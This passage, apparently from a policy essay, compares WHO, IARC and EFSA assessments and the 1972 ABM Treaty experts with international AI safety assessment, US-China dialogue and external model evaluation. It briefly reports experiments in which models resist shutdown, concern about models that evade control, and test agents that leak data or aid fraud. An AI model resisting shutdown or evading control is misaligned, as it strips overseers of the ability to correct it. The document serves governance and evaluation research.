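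WHO's director-general then consults a committee of outside experts and decides whether to declare an international emergency and what to recommend. WHO therefore both assesses a risk and advises on how to manage it, while the AI reports are not supposed to include such advice. A government that turns travellers away against WHO's advice must explain its reasons, but it faces no penalty if it does not.

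### The 2009 influenza pandemic

In April 2009, American scientists identified a new influenza virus, H1N1, which journalists called swine flu. WHO declared an emergency on 25 April and advised countries to watch for unusual illness but keep their borders open. On 11 June the director-general, Margaret Chan, followed the unanimous advice of her emergency committee and raised the alert to Phase 6, the level for a pandemic.

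Harvey Fineberg, then president of the US Institute of Medicine, chaired the official review, published in WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2011). His committee found that experts had good reasons for alarm that spring. Researchers had studied 899 patients in Mexican hospitals, many of them young. Fifty-eight became critically ill, and 41 percent of those died. In August, President Obama's science advisers described a scenario with 30,000 to 90,000 deaths in the United States. The middle of that range was about five times the later estimate.

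By the end of August 2010, laboratories had confirmed 18,449 deaths worldwide from the 2009 influenza pandemic. *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project* (Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues, 2013) explains that this count is far too low because doctors test only a minority of the people whom influenza kills, and many die of a bacterial infection or a heart attack that the virus set off. The researchers compared death records with laboratory data on the virus in 20 countries, then extrapolated to the rest of the world. They estimated 123,000 to 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009. Ordinary influenza causes about as many in a year, but the pandemic's victims were much younger. WHO paid for the study, though an earlier team using a different method had reached a similar total.

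*Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost*, an American study from 2010, adds that the death tolls for the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 are also statistical estimates. Comparing those estimates with the confirmed deaths of 2009 was bound to make the new pandemic look trivial.

Governments responded very differently to the same declaration. France ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than six million people, while Poland bought none. Although WHO had told countries that pork was safe, several banned it from Mexico, the United States and Canada, and one ordered the slaughter of all its pigs.

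Paul Flynn, a British member of parliament, investigated the response to the pandemic for the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE). In *The handling of the H1N1 pandemic*, Flynn (2010) accused WHO of vastly overrating the danger and blamed it, along with European and national authorities, for wasting public money. The assembly adopted much of his criticism that June in *Handling of the H1N1 pandemic* (PACE 2010). Fineberg's committee answered that critics should judge experts by what they knew at the time. This is a good answer for mid-2009, when governments had to order vaccine and nobody knew how severe the pandemic would be, but it doesn't excuse the confusion over what WHO was declaring.

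Phase 6 described only how widely the virus had spread. Two days before the declaration, Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, told journalists that moving to Phase 6 would not mean people were getting sicker, and Chan said that she expected a pandemic of moderate severity. But some European governments had signed expensive "sleeping contracts" for vaccine, which took effect when WHO declared a pandemic, however mild. One of WHO's web pages added to the confusion by saying that pandemics caused "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO staff removed the phrase in May 2009 without explanation. The reviewers accepted that the official definition had depended only on spread, but thought the unexplained change had invited suspicion.

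### The advisers' ties to industry

*WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), an investigation for the medical journal *BMJ* and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, gave critics more grounds for suspicion. Its best-documented case is WHO's 2004 guidance on drugs and vaccines for a future pandemic. Fred Hayden, an influenza specialist, wrote the part on antiviral drugs, which advised countries to stockpile them if they planned to use them. At the time, Roche, the manufacturer of the antiviral oseltamivir (Tamiflu), was paying him for lectures and consultancy. Hayden said that the experts had declared their interests to WHO in 2002, but WHO did not publish the declarations.

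In 2009 WHO also kept the names of the 16 experts on its emergency committee secret, to protect them from outside pressure. Manufacturers had invested about $4 billion in the vaccine, and the declaration activated their contracts, so it was easy to suspect that some committee members had ties to them. Cohen and Carter identified three members. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees that year from GlaxoSmithKline, which made both a vaccine and an antiviral.

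Fineberg's committee had full access to WHO's internal documents and interviewed staff, advisers and company representatives. It found no evidence of actual or attempted commercial influence on WHO's advice or decisions. It pointed out that WHO delayed declaring Phase 6 until the evidence of spread was undeniable, whereas officials trying to enrich vaccine makers would be expected to declare it sooner. Five members of WHO's Emergency Committee and one adviser had declared potential conflicts of interest, but WHO thought none serious enough to exclude them. Fineberg's committee still criticised WHO for managing these conflicts too slowly and for keeping the members' names secret.

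The journalists and the reviewers contradict each other less than it seems. Cohen and Carter documented payments and secrecy but did not show that a payment had changed a decision. Fineberg's committee looked for such a decision and found none, but it could hardly have learned from documents and interviews whether an adviser's sincere goodwill towards a company had influenced his advice. The review was also less independent of WHO than it might have been, because John Mackenzie, who chaired the emergency committee, was at first a member of the group reviewing its work, though he resigned before the end.

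The investigation's account of missing trial data may matter more. Hayden had co-written a Roche-funded study which claimed that oseltamivir cut hospital admissions by 60 percent. Reviewers from the Cochrane Collaboration, which assesses medical evidence, could not verify this because they lacked the full trial data. Roche eventually released its trial reports, and in 2014 the reviewers concluded that the drug shortened adults' symptoms by less than a day and had no proven effect on admissions. Governments had by then spent billions on stockpiles. If WHO had published Hayden's interests in 2004, readers would have had a reason to be careful, but they would still have needed the full trial data to check the claim.

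WHO's *Role of the IHR in the H1N1 Outbreak and Response* records that the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet, urged those states to support all fifteen recommendations of the H1N1 review. WHO now names the members of its emergency committees. Critics of the UN Panel on AI want it to publish its members' interests. The panel could probably avoid some of the trouble WHO had by publishing them before a decision worth billions depends on its advice.

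### COVID-19

WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, and its members disagreed over whether the outbreak was an international emergency. When they met again on 30 January, 18 countries outside China had cases, and people in some of them had caught the virus locally. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency that day.

Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, and Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, led the inquiry that the Health Assembly requested. Their report, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021), described failings "at every critical juncture", beginning with years of warnings that governments had not acted on. They thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, about eight days before one was declared.

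Governments then lost more time than WHO had. UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* quotes the inquiry as calling February 2020 "a lost month", when many more countries could have acted. WHO had given governments sound advice to prepare to find cases early, isolate patients and trace their contacts, but most did not follow it in time. The inquiry compared 28 countries and noted low death tolls in several that acted straight after the declaration. Those countries had other advantages, such as recent experience of similar outbreaks, so early action doesn't explain the whole difference. A government that did little in February would probably have done little with eight extra days in January. Those days mattered more to governments that were ready to act, because cases were doubling every few days.

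In March 2020, WHO wrongly announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. Its experts believed that people mostly caught the virus from droplets that fall to the ground within a metre or two. If the virus also floats in the air of a room, ventilation matters a good deal and keeping a short distance matters less. In July, 239 scientists publicly asked WHO to recognise airborne spread. WHO conceded that it was possible, changed its public guidance in 2021, and settled its terminology only in 2024. The Independent's *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* dates the official reversal to 2024.

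Until June 2020, WHO also did not recommend masks for healthy members of the public. It said there was no evidence that they helped, and it worried that hospitals would run short. The first statement was roughly true, because few trials had tested masks outside hospitals, but many people took it to mean that masks did not work. Such a mistake is forgivable in the first weeks of a new disease. The announcement about airborne spread is harder to excuse, because WHO stated as fact something it did not know. Part of the trouble seems to have been the choice of experts. WHO listened mainly to specialists in hospital infection, who demanded strong proof before they would call a disease airborne. Physicists who study how particles move through air found the idea plausible from the start. In Haas's terms, the two groups had different tests of validity.

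The advice against travel restrictions is the hardest to classify. WHO gave it on 30 January, and the United States announced the next day that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China. By the end of March nearly every country had restrictions of some kind. In a 2020 study in *Science*, Matteo Chinazzi and colleagues estimated that China's ban on travel from Wuhan delayed the epidemic within China by only three to five days, but cut exported cases by nearly 80 percent for a few weeks. New Zealand closed its border to most foreigners, quarantined returning residents, and stayed largely free of the virus for more than a year. The American ban was much looser, since citizens could still return from China, and the virus spread widely despite it. So the advice was wrong for a country that could close its border tightly and use the time gained, but not obviously wrong for the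 rest.

WHO also gave this advice because countries that expect bans as soon as they report an outbreak may hide the next one. No single government has much incentive to consider that risk, and a minister could accept the argument and still decide that protecting her own citizens came first. The advice mixed a factual claim about how well restrictions work with a judgement about what is worth sacrificing for honest reporting, so governments that rejected the judgement appeared to be rejecting the science. WHO would have done better to state the two separately.

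World Politics Review criticized the inquiry for offering no mechanism to make states comply with its proposals. Governments amended the Regulations in 2024 to add a higher level of alert, called a pandemic emergency, but added no penalties. The United States rejected the amendments in 2025.

### Glyphosate

In 2015, two respected bodies gave governments opposite answers on whether glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, causes cancer. In March, the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of WHO, brought together 17 experts from 11 countries, who classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". In November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU, concluded that it was unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans. All but one of the national experts who took part agreed with EFSA's conclusion.

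Officials usually explain this by the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm, while risk also depends on how likely the harm is at actual levels of exposure. Bleach in a locked cupboard is as hazardous as bleach in a drinking glass, but the risk is much lower. IARC assesses hazards, so it grades the strength of the evidence that something can cause cancer at some dose and does not estimate how many people will get cancer from ordinary contact with it. It puts red meat and night shift work in the same category as glyphosate. EFSA also considered exposure and set an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight.

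This explanation is incomplete, because EFSA's conclusion was also about hazard. The two bodies would have disagreed even if EFSA had never estimated exposure. They also differed in which evidence they reviewed and how they interpreted it.

| | IARC | EFSA |
|---|---|---|
| What the experts assessed | Glyphosate and the commercial weedkillers that contain it | Mainly glyphosate on its own |
| Which studies they used | Published or publicly available ones | Those, and unpublished studies from manufacturers |
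| Cancer in people | Limited evidence of a link with non-Hodgkin lymphoma | Very limited evidence of a link |
| Cancer in animals | Sufficient evidence | No evidence |
| Damage to DNA | Strong evidence | Unlikely |

Under IARC's rules, limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals normally make a substance "probably carcinogenic", so the animal studies mattered a lot. A 1983 mouse study that both bodies considered shows how they could read the same numbers differently. Kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 male mice given no glyphosate, 0 of 49 on a low dose, 1 of 50 on a middle dose and 3 of 50 on a high dose. If glyphosate had no effect, an upward trend with dose at least this strong across all four groups would occur by chance about 3 percent of the time. When only the high-dose and untreated groups are compared, a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur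 by chance about 32 percent of the time.

Both calculations are correct. IARC's experts relied on the trend, which uses more of the data. EFSA gave more weight to the direct comparison, the lack of a consistent pattern in other studies, and the high dose, which was almost 10,000 times the acceptable daily intake. EFSA's caution is partly justified, because testing a hundred kinds of tumour for a trend will produce about three results this strong even if the substance is harmless. But an effect at a very high dose is still evidence of a hazard, which is what IARC was assessing.

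IARC's and EFSA's choices of studies also had drawbacks. IARC's experts use only public evidence so that outsiders can check their work, but this rule made them leave out unpublished results from a study of more than 50,000 American pesticide users. The chair of the IARC group had worked on that study and knew of the results. The researchers published them in 2018 and reported no link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma. EFSA had more data, but much of it came from companies that sell glyphosate, and the public could not read the key studies until an EU court ordered their release in 2019. In 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, because of evidence that employees of Monsanto, the main manufacturer, had helped write it without credit.

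Governments mostly relied on the scientific bodies their laws required them to follow, rather than trying to settle the scientific argument themselves. California must list substances that IARC finds carcinogenic, so it listed glyphosate in 2017. EU governments followed their own agencies and renewed glyphosate's licence that year, with 18 of 28 in favour. In 2023 they did not reach the required majority for or against renewal, so the European Commission renewed the licence for ten years. President Macron had promised in 2017 to end glyphosate use in France within three years, but did not.

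Colombia's government is the most likely to have changed its policy because of the assessment. It had sprayed coca fields with glyphosate from aircraft for two decades, with American money and encouragement. In 2015 its health ministry cited IARC's finding and recommended a halt, and the government stopped spraying within two months of the classification. But it was also negotiating peace with the FARC rebels, who wanted the spraying to end. IARC's finding may have caused the decision, affected only its timing, or merely helped the government justify it.

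### What membership of WHO secures

On 22 January 2026, the American government announced that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO. By law, the United States had to give a year's notice and pay what it owed. It gave the notice but did not pay. Goodman (2026), in *Trump administration completes US' split from the World Health Organization*, put the debt at about $260 million, while The Independent cited WHO's figure of about $280 million. Lawrence Gostin, a health law expert at Georgetown University, told Goodman that the country cannot legally leave without paying, but that WHO has no power to make it pay.

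Some of the official US reasons for leaving WHO concerned expert advice. WIBC's *Trump Administration Finalizes U.S. Withdrawal From WHO* reports that the health department accused WHO of delaying an emergency declaration and of praising China despite evidence that it was suppressing information. The complaint about delay is fair, as is the department's complaint about airborne spread. But the United States itself wasted February 2020, after WHO had declared the emergency. Officials also complained about matters unrelated to science, such as that the country paid too much and that no American had ever been director-general. WHO's mistakes look more like support for the decision to leave than its main cause, since President Trump signed the order on his first day back in office.

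The American withdrawal from WHO shows fairly clearly what members get. American officials no longer take part in WHO's committees and technical working groups, apparently including the group that chooses strains for influenza vaccines. When reporters asked whether Americans would attend the next meeting on vaccine strains, the administration said it was still discussing this. Officials also acknowledged that they had not solved the loss of access to other countries' data, which could give early warning of a pandemic. The administration intends to replace WHO's network with agreements between governments, and had signed them with dozens of countries by December 2025. These may work reasonably well with friendly states, but the next pandemic could begin in a country without an agreement.

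WHO has also lost money and staff. In October, the Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reported in *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* that WHO had cut its basic budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, because other countries had also reduced their contributions. It had merged 76 headquarters departments into 34 and lost 2,371 of its 9,401 staff. China promised an extra $500 million over five years in May 2025, but 17 months later nobody had found a record of a payment.

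Membership therefore gave states information and a say in technical decisions, and it gave WHO money for its work, but members could still reject its findings and advice. The United States was a member when it ignored the advice on travel. A state that disagrees with WHO still has a practical reason to stay, because it loses data if it leaves. Governments have no such reason to support the AI reports, because anyone can read them. The American government lost very little when it declined to sign the second International AI Safety Report or voted against the UN Panel. States would lose more by leaving a body that shared confidential test results or incident reports among its members, but outsiders would find that body harder to trust.

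### How far the comparison with AI holds

No treaty obliges governments to tell one another about dangerous AI incidents. California and the EU have reporting rules for developers, but the reports go to their own officials. Experience with international health reporting suggests that a treaty would help less than its drafters might hope. WHO's review describes an internal study of 684 health events between June 2007 and January 2009. National contact points were the first to report only 107, or 16 percent. In another survey, 40 percent of contact points said they needed clearance from two or three people or offices before they could notify WHO.

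WHO learned of most events from sources other than the government concerned, such as news reports, and then asked that government to confirm them. The duty to answer such questions may be as valuable as the duty to report. A duty to answer would be less effective for AI, because someone has to know enough to ask. An outbreak puts patients in hospitals, where doctors and journalists can notice them, but an AI system that misbehaves inside a company may leave no trace visible to outsiders.

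Independent data are also scarcer for frontier AI than for disease outbreaks. Many laboratories can analyse a virus once they have a sample, and hospitals that report deaths have no product to protect. Frontier AI is more like oseltamivir or glyphosate, where manufacturers ran many of the important studies. Outsiders eventually got the oseltamivir data through pressure on Roche and the glyphosate data through the EU court, but only after governments had made their main decisions. The EU now publishes most of the safety studies that companies submit to EFSA when they apply for approval. Governments could require the same for AI safety tests, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker.

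Health experts have past cases to learn from, but they have few. Fineberg's committee warned that the four influenza pandemics since 1918 were too few to show whether pandemics are getting milder. Preparation can also mislead, as it did when planners spent a decade worrying about a bird flu that killed about 60 percent of confirmed patients but rarely passed between people. The virus that arrived in 2009 was mild and spread within days. AI experts have plenty of cyberattacks to study, but no case in which people permanently lost control of an advanced system. Most of their evidence on that danger, such as experiments in which models resist being shut down, is about hazard in IARC's sense, not risk.

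In the 2009 influenza pandemic, doctors could see within weeks that most patients recovered, though it took years to estimate the deaths. Cancer takes decades to appear, so three years after IARC's verdict researchers were still publishing new results about people who had used the weedkiller since the 1990s. AI poses both kinds of risk. Defenders can count attacks each month and see whether a safeguard works, but it might not be possible to test whether people can control a much more capable system until one exists. Evidence about AI also goes out of date faster than evidence about the 2009 virus, which changed little during the pandemic.

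A false alarm wastes money and reduces trust, and it may also make experts slower to give the next warning. The 2009 influenza alarm left some countries with vaccine they could not use, and Flynn feared that people would ignore the next warning. Médecins Sans Frontières warned in March 2014 that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was unprecedented, but WHO did not declare an emergency until August. Internal emails obtained by the Associated Press show that officials worried about angering the affected countries and hurting their economies. The criticism over influenza may have added to their caution, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

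With AI, the harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A few extra weeks of testing would do little harm if the warning proved wrong. A long halt could deprive people of useful medicines or software, and a country that halted alone might fall behind its rivals. So governments can reasonably act on weak evidence when a measure does little harm and is easy to reverse, and ask for better evidence before doing more. To avoid repeating the mistake in the sleeping contracts, officials should check any law that takes effect when an AI model reaches some level of capability. They need to know whether that level indicates the danger they care about, or only how far the technology has advanced.

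## Rivalry between states and company control of the evidence

The American and Chinese governments expect frontier AI to affect which of them is stronger, whereas a flu virus gives no country an advantage over its rivals. A few companies also own most of the evidence about frontier AI. Critics of the theory of epistemic communities can therefore raise two objections that matter much less for health advice: states may refuse to let experts define their interests when power is at stake, and the experts may not see enough of the evidence to advise anyone.

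### The argument that rivalry sidelines experts

Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, applied the theory to the AI safety movement in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He concludes that the movement acquired many attributes of an epistemic community but failed to gain lasting influence in either country. In Washington, the Biden administration was at first open to safety regulation, but political divisions, pressure to deregulate and renewed interest in AI's strategic uses hindered it. In Beijing, the state supported principles of AI ethics and included experts in its institutions, but its policy put ideological conformity and national security first.

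Kalish blames competition between great powers. This is a realist argument, which assumes that states act mainly in pursuit of power. On this view, governments listen to experts until the advice conflicts with that pursuit.

Kalish's cases do not separate rivalry from other possible causes, though. Many American companies and politicians would want fewer rules even if China had no AI industry, and Chinese censorship is much older than the competition over AI. The experts were also divided about how people might lose control of AI, and Haas would expect governments to ignore a divided community even without rivalry between states. The period Kalish studied also ends just before the first full International AI Safety Report, so he mostly observed a movement that wanted rules, rather than governments' responses to a joint assessment.

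A better test would be a case where experts agreed on the main point while two hostile states competed over their most powerful weapons.

### How arms-control experts shaped the 1972 treaty

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which allowed each country only two sites for shooting down incoming missiles, with up to 100 interceptors per site. Both governments thus agreed to leave most of their own cities undefended. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, attributes the idea to an American epistemic community. No two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations depended on theories and abstract models that specialists supplied.

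The idea developed in the late 1950s and early 1960s among strategists such as Thomas Schelling and physicists such as Jerome Wiesner. They thought arms control should make war less likely, whether or not it reduced the number of weapons. Neither superpower would attack first if it knew the other could still strike back. A nationwide defence would weaken that assurance, because a country that struck first might hope to stop the few missiles its enemy had left.

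Defence also looked like an arms race that would leave both sides poorer and neither safer. If it costs three dollars to stop a warhead that costs one dollar to build, then whenever one side adds interceptors, the other can restore its threat for a third of what they cost.

Some of these specialists then took office. President Kennedy made Wiesner his science adviser in 1961, and Congress created an Arms Control and Disarmament Agency the same year. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, came to oppose a nationwide missile defense and argued against it inside the government. Adler describes this as political selection, in which the American government chose the specialists' ideas over those of their intellectual and policy rivals as its basis for negotiating with Moscow.

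Soviet leaders at first found the idea of limiting missile defence perverse. When McNamara explained it to Premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, Kosygin objected that defence was moral and attack was not. But American scientists had been making the same case to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial meetings that began in 1957, and some of those colleagues advised the Soviet government. By the early 1970s Soviet negotiators were pressing for such limits.

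Adler's account is a good answer to the claim that experts never define interests where power is at stake. It also shows that an expert community can begin within one country. Most studies had looked at experts working across borders, whereas Adler argues that a national group worked out the theory and its government then carried it abroad. The community also does not have to be very united, since the arms controllers were several factions that shared some common ground against their opponents.

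There were other reasons for the ABM Treaty. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three explanations of war. People who blame influence groups seek disarmament, those who blame weapons seek stability, and those who blame particular actors seek advantage. The treaty's supporters managed to serve all three purposes, so a senator or general could support it without believing the specialists' theory of stability. The Senate had only narrowly approved a limited missile defence in 1969, so American negotiators were giving up something that Congress might have stopped funding. The Soviets had reason to fear that the Americans would build the better system. As with the ozone treaty, governments took the advice when they did not have to give up very much to follow it.

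The experts' definition of the American interest lasted thirty years, a long time for a foreign policy, until a new government decided that the United States needed missile defences and withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### Verification, numbers and private firms

The ABM Treaty was unusually easy to check. Missile defence needs enormous radars, and each side could photograph the other's from space. The treaty forbade interference with the satellites. When the Soviets built a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow one, the United States spotted it by satellite in 1983, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation.

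In the spring of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal process for inspections. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) describe in *Governing dual-use technologies* how the Soviet Union then secretly developed biological weapons, which defectors revealed. They add that the United States later rejected a proposed way of verifying the convention, partly because inspectors might learn its companies' secrets.

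AI resembles biology more than missile defence in this respect. Satellite images can show a data centre and perhaps help estimate its power use, but they cannot show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or serving adverts. To find out, inspectors would need to see code and records that the companies consider their most valuable property. Wasil and colleagues expect governments to allow more transparency when they think the danger is greater. If so, governments would have to agree on an assessment of the danger before they allowed serious inspection, although a good assessment depends partly on what inspectors would find.

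On-site inspection can also stop for political reasons. Under the New START treaty, American and Russian inspectors visited each other's nuclear bases for years. Russia halted the visits in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits, but neither could verify the other's compliance as well as before.

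In 1972 two governments could settle the matter between them. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists regulators, operators of critical infrastructure, AI laboratories, cloud providers and civil society among those who would have to coordinate in an AI emergency, and observes that none has authority over all the others. This may matter less for a treaty on training the most advanced models, because the United States and China have about nine-tenths of the computing power in the largest AI clusters. But criminals and small states can use a model once somebody has released it, so an agreement between the two countries could not contain every danger.

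The role of private firms is the most important difference. Companies built missiles too, but governments ordered them, owned them and held the test results. Physicists who advised on missile defence often had security clearances and had seen the data. An AI company owns its models and decides who may examine them. Mengesha argues that companies gain from staying vague about how they would respond to a danger, because this preserves their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. He adds that companies prepare too little for emergencies because they would bear the costs while everybody shared the benefits.

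The arms controllers' argument was also better supported than its AI counterpart. Their claim that a race hurts both sides follows easily from the relative costs of missiles and interceptors. The same claim about AI follows only if racing makes a catastrophe reasonably likely, and experts disagree about whether it does.

Mengesha cites experiments in which players must pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When they are unsure where the threshold for catastrophe lies, their contributions collapse, even among players who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Each expects the others to hold back. Governments that hear very different estimates of AI risk from their experts are in a similar position.

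### What American and Chinese documents have in common

If rivalry determined everything, Chinese and American officials and companies should see different dangers, or at least describe them very differently. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, tested this on 44 documents collected in April 2024, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The documents included laws, standards, policy papers, and companies' white papers and reports on new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side told its own people.

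Bilingual researchers read the documents line by line, extracted 430 passages, and sorted them by the risk and the policy discussed. Two authors then separately judged how far the countries agreed on each topic, and settled differences between their judgments by discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Users who lack information about a system; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; bringing companies, academics and others together |
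| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems nobody can interpret; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on inputs such as computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The agreement is strongest on subjects that matter to any company with customers. An unreliable product is bad for business in both countries, and admitting this gives a rival no advantage. Risk assessments and disclosure are at the bottom of the table, which is less encouraging because an international assessment needs both.

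The American and Chinese governments have both treated dangerous capabilities as an AI risk but meant different things by the term. The concern in Biden's 2023 executive order was how much AI would add to an attacker's ability to make chemical or biological weapons, beyond what he could already find online. A Chinese state research academy tested models for information about hazardous chemicals, but classified it as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass the Chinese test by refusing to discuss a poison and still help a patient attacker who asked innocent-looking questions. Both sides also worried about AI that writes malware. There was some concern in the Chinese documents about models that copy themselves or evade control, but far more discussion of it in the American ones.

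These findings are dated on the American side, because 161 of the 189 American passages came from executive-branch documents, many of them from the Biden order, which Trump revoked. Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge the problem and expect some continuity, but they quote Vice-President J.D. Vance as saying that "the AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety". The overlap has probably grown on the Chinese side, since China's national framework now covers loss of control and weapons of mass destruction.

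GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from July, goes further, finding agreement across the major powers on four dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. It also notes that several governments use a similar amount of computing power, around 10²⁶ operations, to identify the most advanced models. The article promotes a report that recommends a global compact, and its heading calls these risks ones "nobody disputes", although the text describes the fourth as the most debated. Its strongest evidence is a remark by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in May that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists. The two governments share an interest in doing so, which is why Siddiqui and colleagues had suggested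 a dialogue on that subject.

### Research that continued while governments disagreed

Some American and Chinese researchers kept working together after official cooperation stalled. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes the longest-running channel, which the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University opened in October 2019. Delegations of nearly 40 experts have held twelve rounds of meetings, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president. Private foundations pay for the meetings, so neither government can end them by cutting funding.

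The participants published a glossary of AI terms in national security in August 2024, with American and Chinese definitions side by side, and updated it in January 2026. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have also held a fifth meeting, in London. In March 2026 researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met Chinese scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai to compare their countries' rules on frontier AI.

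China Focus claims that this cooperation intensified under the second Trump administration. The essay shows that the cooperation survived, but it lists meetings without comparing their number or results with earlier years, and several of its examples began under Biden. It also contrasts AI with climate policy, where joint work depended on presidents and their envoys and shrank when Trump withdrew support. That contrast is convincing, although work that needs no government support may survive partly because governments are not paying attention to it.

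Little from these dialogues seems to reach American officials. China Focus observes that the people who attend them and the people who brief Congress on competition with China mostly belong to separate professional circles. There is no procedure for passing the glossary's definitions to the American standards agency.

Foreign contacts may have mattered more in China. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), concern about AI safety there began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Prominent Chinese figures took part in the Bletchley summit and signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, which helped make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China, though a lower one than economic growth. Soviet physicists had played a similar role after Pugwash, but they were responding to an American government that had already adopted its own experts' idea and was ready to negotiate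 on it. Chinese scientists had no such partner in Washington for most of 2025 and early 2026.

### What outside experts can see

Even a united community with access to both governments would have to rely on evidence that companies control. Outside testers usually have black-box access, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers, much as a paying customer can. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that even this access is at the developer's discretion. Outsiders very rarely get to examine a model's internal workings, source code or training data, or the results of the company's own tests.

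If a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a black-box tester learns only that it refused those questions on that day. She does not learn whether the model has the knowledge, whether someone could extract it by removing the safeguards, or whether the company has seen the model behave worse in private. She also cannot test a model that the company uses only internally, unless the company invites her to.

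*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that companies typically give outside evaluators limited access, technical information and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access without explaining what that means, so the paper proposes a set of access levels. Better access should reduce the number of tests that wrongly clear a model. It would also take up the company's staff time and might lead to leaks of its secrets, though the paper describes a leak as unlikely.

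An evaluator needs more than access to be independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions. Evaluators must be able to choose their methods and publish their findings without undue influence, run and repeat the tests themselves, and continue their work over time. A university group that relies on free credits from an AI company may be free to publish whatever it likes this year but still hesitate to publish unfavourable findings, because the company could refuse to renew the credits.

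### What the institutes have tested together

Government institutes should be better placed than a university group. Ten of them, from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, cooperate in a network founded in 2024. China is not a member, so the network can show whether friendly governments can produce a joint finding, but not whether rivals would accept it.

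The International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes a change of mandate too, and Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* adds that Britain became the network's coordinator. Dropping the word "safety" may have helped to keep the United States in the network, since the American institute had dropped it from its name six months earlier.

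The network has published three joint tests. The first, in November 2024, was a trial run. In the second, in February 2025, members tested whether models' safeguards hold up in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) explains that the main aims were to develop a common approach and to find out whether one AI model can judge another's answers as well as a person can. The third, in July 2025, was about agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) states that the models' results were again secondary to the methods. Neither report lists the United States among the participants.

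*International joint testing exercise*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, summarises the third test. In the half that Singapore led, testers ran two models as agents on about 1,500 tasks in nine languages and checked whether they would leak sensitive information or help with fraud. In English, the models behaved safely about 40 percent of the time. The best combinations of model and risk reached only 60 to 70 percent, compared with about 99 percent in the earlier test of conversation. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but agents seem harder to make safe than chatbots.

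The testers also had two other models grade the agents and compared their grades with those of human reviewers. The models disagreed with the humans in about 23 and 28 percent of cases, and were too lenient in most languages. This matters because companies increasingly use AI to grade AI.

Britain led the other half, on cyberattacks. The British, Australian and EU institutes each ran the same two open models on the same public tests, then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. The testers also found that faults in the test environment had affected between 13 and 40 percent of the tasks the models failed, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

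In Haas's terms, the institutes have been working on shared tests of validity, which AI experts as a whole lack. They have not produced a joint finding about any company's product. In the third test, they identified the models by letter, not name, so a minister who read the summary would not learn which models to worry about.

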